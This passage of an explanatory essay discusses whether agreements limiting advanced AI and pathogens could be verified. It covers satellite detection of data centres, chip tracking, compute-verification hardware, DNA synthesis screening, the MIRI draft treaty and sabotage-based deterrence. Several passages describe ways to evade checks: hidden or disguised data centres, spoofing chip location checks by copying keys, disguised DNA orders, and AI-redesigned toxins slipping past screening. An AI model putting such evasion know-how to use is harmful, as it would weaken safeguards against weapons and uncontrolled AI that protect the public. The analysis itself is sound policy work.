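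Trump does not object to all cooperation. EconoTimes reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of his meeting with Xi that day, he called for the two countries to work together on "super intelligence", though the account describes no specific mechanism. He seems to prefer talks with one rival to a system in which many smaller countries could outvote the United States.

Other governments could write rules without the United States, but they would have trouble using the kind of trade restrictions that worked for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. American companies make many of the leading AI systems and design most of the advanced chips, so a group of countries that refused to buy them would probably hurt itself more than the United States. The United States would have far more leverage if it wanted an agreement, because it could allow chip sales only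 to countries that accepted the rules. It already restricts chip sales to China, but China cannot end those restrictions by joining a safety agreement, as it could end the restrictions on CFCs by joining the Montreal Protocol.

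## Whether agreements on AI and pathogens could be checked

Scientists were able to trace banned CFC production to eastern China because the gas drifts across borders. Training an AI system or keeping a virus in a freezer sends nothing abroad that a neighbouring country could measure, so governments that agreed to limit either would need another way to check compliance.

### Telling uses apart, and what inspectors would see

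Almost every weapon draws on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two features of a technology determine how much this complicates arms control. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If this is hard, inspectors have to look closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If its use is widespread, close inspection also reveals much that is unrelated to the agreement, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

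| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties that satellites could check | Warships and aircraft: treaties with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: treaties with intrusive inspection | Biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons: almost no treaties |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little about the country's army, so the country can tolerate the visit. Biotechnology has spread through medicine and industry since the 1950s, and the only treaty in its part of the table is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

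Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the same "dead zone" as biotechnology. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and inspecting that code could reveal how many other systems work. They think these obstacles are insurmountable, and suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they build. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a drone attack, but not for an irreversible loss of control over AI.

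They did not include AI among the 24 technologies they studied, so their conclusion about it is a forecast. Their account of missiles shows that the military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and American analysts could easily distinguish them from space rockets, which may help explain why SALT I succeeded where the Freeze had failed.

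An AI agreement could also limit all very large AI projects, so that inspectors would not have to tell civilian uses from military ones. It would then have to rely on inputs that inspectors can count.

| | Nuclear material | Pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Reactors and enrichment plants | Few, since ordinary laboratory equipment is enough | Specialised chips, large data centres and their electricity |
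| Speed of breakout | Months to a year for a first bomb's worth | Possibly weeks, for a state with a vaccine plant | Days to months, depending on the number of chips |
| Owners | Mostly states and closely regulated utilities | Universities, hospitals and drug companies, as well as states | Mostly private companies |
| Secrets an inspector might see | Mainly nuclear ones | Drug recipes and defences against germ weapons | AI systems, customers' data and military plans |

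AI resembles nuclear material in its inputs and biotechnology in its secrets.

### Pathogens: inspecting laboratories and screening DNA

Inspectors can account for plutonium by weight, but this doesn't work for pathogens because they grow. A government could destroy its stocks in front of inspectors and regrow them from a hidden vial. It could also sterilise its equipment before a visit, and that equipment might have a legitimate use in making vaccines.

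UN inspectors in Iraq had more success tracking a bulky input, the growth medium that laboratories use to grow bacteria. In early 1995 they reported that Iraq had imported tonnes of it that it could not account for. That July Iraq admitted making biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. This method can expose an industrial programme that relies on imports, but it would probably miss a small laboratory working on a contagious virus, because such a virus needs no large stockpile.

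Russia, the United States and Britain tried mutual visits under a 1992 agreement. Western teams visited former Biopreparat sites, and Russian teams visited American sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before Western inspectors had seen Russia's military laboratories.

DNA synthesis screening addresses the danger that someone with the right skills could order DNA from a company and use it to build a virus without ever obtaining a sample. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

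Many large DNA suppliers voluntarily screen orders, but their checks can miss dangerous ones. In a test reported in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them delivered. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Buyers could also bypass suppliers by making DNA in their own laboratories with desktop machines. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

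Screening is mainly a defence against terrorists and reckless individuals, whom rival governments both want to stop, so it is a promising subject for agreement. Each government could also check the other's suppliers without entering a laboratory, by placing test orders as the MIT group did. But screening cannot show that a state has no weapons programme, because a state can make its own DNA. Nearly every supplier would also have to screen its orders, since a terrorist needs only one careless supplier.

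### Finding the data centres

If the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one AI system, inspectors would first have to find the places where such training could happen.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures the size of computing sites in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of them uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers stand out on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

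These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think active concealment would make it impossible to rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 chips under the sea, but only with difficulty. Disguising the data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

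The table below shows how long different sites would need to carry out 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications), the limit in the strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The calculation assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The last column also assumes that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, in line with past trends.

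| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach the same capability after three years of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 day |
| 100 | 9½ months | 11 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 67 days |

Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce this limit, because a site with 1,000 chips could break it in a month without standing out. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. Reaching that limit would take 10,000 chips about eight years and 100,000 chips about nine and a half months, so satellites would be much more useful. A stricter limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is harder to check.

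### Accounting for the chips

Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory and follow them to registered data centres. The small number of suppliers makes this easier. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China also makes its own AI chips, so an agreement would need inspectors in Chinese factories.

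Existing chips are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check a chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. The owner might still cheat by copying the chip's secret key to another device that answers in its place.

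At a registered site, inspectors can compare the chips' serial numbers with their list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also suggests checking for undeclared chips by comparing the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need.

### Checking the computing without copying the system

A trained AI system consists of billions of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the system. Companies will not give them to a rival's inspectors, so the inspectors need a way to check the companies' work without taking a copy of the weights.

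In one method, the company saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training and records the data it used in between. It gives the inspectors a hash of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy but does not reveal the weights. Later, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. Computers that both governments have examined and jointly guard on the company's premises repeat the training for those intervals and compare the results with the saved copies. The inspectors learn only whether the results match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes several versions of this method.

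Repeating the declared work does not reveal undeclared work, so the inspectors must also show that the declared work used all of the site's capacity. This calculation must be accurate, because a site with 10,000 chips can do about 10²⁵ operations a month. If its records account for 90 per cent of them, the other 10 per cent is enough to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

Engineers have proposed devices that would keep these records automatically. Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a processor that sits beside the AI chip and produces private receipts for its work. A company could add up the receipts to prove it had stayed within a limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching the link between the data centre and the outside world instead, so that neither side has to trust a processor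 made by the other.

These devices are not ready for use between rivals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined six kinds of check and found plausible solutions to every problem they identified. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack. The researchers expect that states could get around the devices in or attached to the chips until much more research is done.

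Even perfect records would show only what a company computed, but not whether the resulting system is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear treaties, whose inspectors could tell missiles apart by measuring neutrons. AI has no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept.

### Asking the staff

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them the closest to ready. They would also help to check limits on research, which leaves few physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a hypothetical authority with staff from several countries, whose inspectors would do such work.

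If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them will report it that year. With 20 people, the chance is 18 per cent. The assumed 1 per cent may be far too high for a closed state, as the long secrecy of the Soviet germ weapons programme suggests.

Two trends weaken all of these methods. One is the efficiency gain shown in the earlier table. The other is that some AI systems now become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question. This computing, called inference, can be spread across many sites and looks much like the ordinary work of serving customers.

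| Method | State in 2026 | Effect of better efficiency | Effect of dispersed inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Works above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them | Dangerous training fits into smaller buildings | Small sites have no visible signs |
| Accounting for chips | Feasible for new chips, but many existing ones are missing | A small number of missing chips becomes enough | Small groups of chips below the reporting limit add up |
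| Checking the computing | Mostly designs that a state could still get around | A banned project is a smaller share of a site's work | A limit on training does not cover it |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now, with unknown effectiveness | Smaller teams have fewer people who might talk | Staff who run a system may not know how others use it |

### A pause that gets harder to keep

Verification has to detect violations early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

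In his example, each country's computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that begins to cheat after 24 months can therefore reach the frozen frontier in 5.74 months. Monitoring is worth its price to both countries only while the follower would need at least 6.89 months to get there, which is true until month 18.9. Halving the price extends the pause to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

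These dates depend on invented payoffs, so they are not forecasts. The model also doesn't count the secrets inspectors might learn as a drawback of monitoring. But the mechanism is relevant to proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. The two countries could delay these dates by limiting chip production as well as training.

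### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, has published a complete draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

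| What a country or company wants to do | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Train a system with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Train one with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Train one with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only at a monitored site |
| Do research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

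The numbers are the drafters' best guesses. The limit of 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is reasonable given the earlier table, because 16 chips would need five years to reach the main limit. The main limit is below the amount of computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system released in January 2025. People could keep using existing systems but could not train new ones on that scale.

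The ban on research is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues call it regrettable but necessary. If methods kept improving at the past rate, then after three years, work that now takes 16 chips five years would take them 67 days, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the invention underlying today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

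A government could abuse the power to track chips and question scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who doubt it, the surveillance would do certain harm for a speculative benefit.

The treaty would also leave large numbers of chips in place. A government could expel the inspectors and exceed the limit in three days using 10,000 chips, though building a system far more capable than today's would take longer. If the chips and the factories were destroyed, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, but many harmless uses would also end. The drafters chose to keep the chips and rely on other countries to respond quickly.

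The conditions for ending the treaty are also hard to define. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the restrictions is an established consensus on how to make superintelligence safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such conditions are hard to verify, and that a government with no plausible way out is more likely to cheat. The NPT's members have argued for decades about whether the nuclear powers are disarming in good faith, which is also a matter of judgement.

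Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is willing to sign, and suggest starting with transparency measures. If a country violated the treaty, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of disruption could restrain states without a treaty. They say a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state would know this and hold back, without having to trust the others or rely on inspectors. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured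 destruction of the Cold War.

Critics, among them analysts at RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation for an attack everyone can see. A state planning sabotage has to strike first, based on an estimate of how close a rival's secret project is to success. It loses if it waits too long, and may start a war over an ordinary commercial system if it acts too early.

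Sabotage also requires much of the information that verification requires, but the attacker must get it without the other side's help. If a project uses five hidden sites and the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of finding and disabling each one, the chance of disabling all five is only 33 per cent. An attack can leave inspectors knowing less than before, as the strikes on Iran in 2025 did.

The threat may still have some value. A government that knows its data centres are vulnerable has a reason to reassure its rivals, for instance by admitting inspectors, but it has an equally good reason to hide the data centres.

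### Staying ahead instead of agreement

Others think the United States and its allies are safer with a clear lead than with an agreement they cannot check. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would give American developers time for safety work when they most needed it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies build a lead, partly by denying their adversaries chips, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits.

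The argument is strongest if only one side would keep to an agreement, and weaker if the main danger is loss of control, because the country in the lead could then cause the catastrophe itself. The lead must also be long enough to be useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Gan's figure is 12 months, which is still short for a problem that might take decades to solve.

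Export controls could make an agreement easier to enforce, at least for the leader. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the nuclear case, by contrast, parity helped the superpowers to agree. But China is unlikely to sign an agreement that makes its inferiority permanent, and controls give it a reason to build its own chip industry, which would be harder to monitor.

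### The calls of 2026

Amodei had moved closer to the case for restraint by 12 September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, to coordinate the pace of progress, and to support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. In October, current and former employees of AI companies testified at a New York City Council hearing.

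Embedded evaluators would give companies practice with inspection and might reveal which secrets it actually puts at risk. But a Chinese official has little reason to trust an evaluator invited by an American company. If only American companies slow down, they may also increase the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, two domestic rules that lower the leader's own risk raise the risk for the world, because the follower keeps racing and catches up when AI is most dangerous.

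### New chip controls in a summit week

Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Washington restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that rent significant amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Under the rule, which CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) calls temporary, companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need licences for advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

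The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent pushed for it over the Commerce Department's resistance, according to Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*. Bessent also leads the American side in the AI dialogue, so he was restricting China's computing power while negotiating with China about AI risk.

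China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. Yet Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

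Beijing had cancelled talks in 2022 and 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan, but it went ahead with this meeting despite the dispute over chips. It had more to lose this time, since it wanted to prevent further controls and preserve a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Some American officials thought it was only waiting for Trump to leave before it responded. The episode shows that two governments can talk while competing hard, but the talks did not soften the competition, and neither side had to accept a limit on its own AI.

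The export controls may still produce tools that an agreement could use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using export enforcement to test location checks before governments need them for a treaty. China may distrust a tool that the United States developed for use against it. In July 2025, after American politicians had called for tracking devices in exported chips, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in chips it sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.
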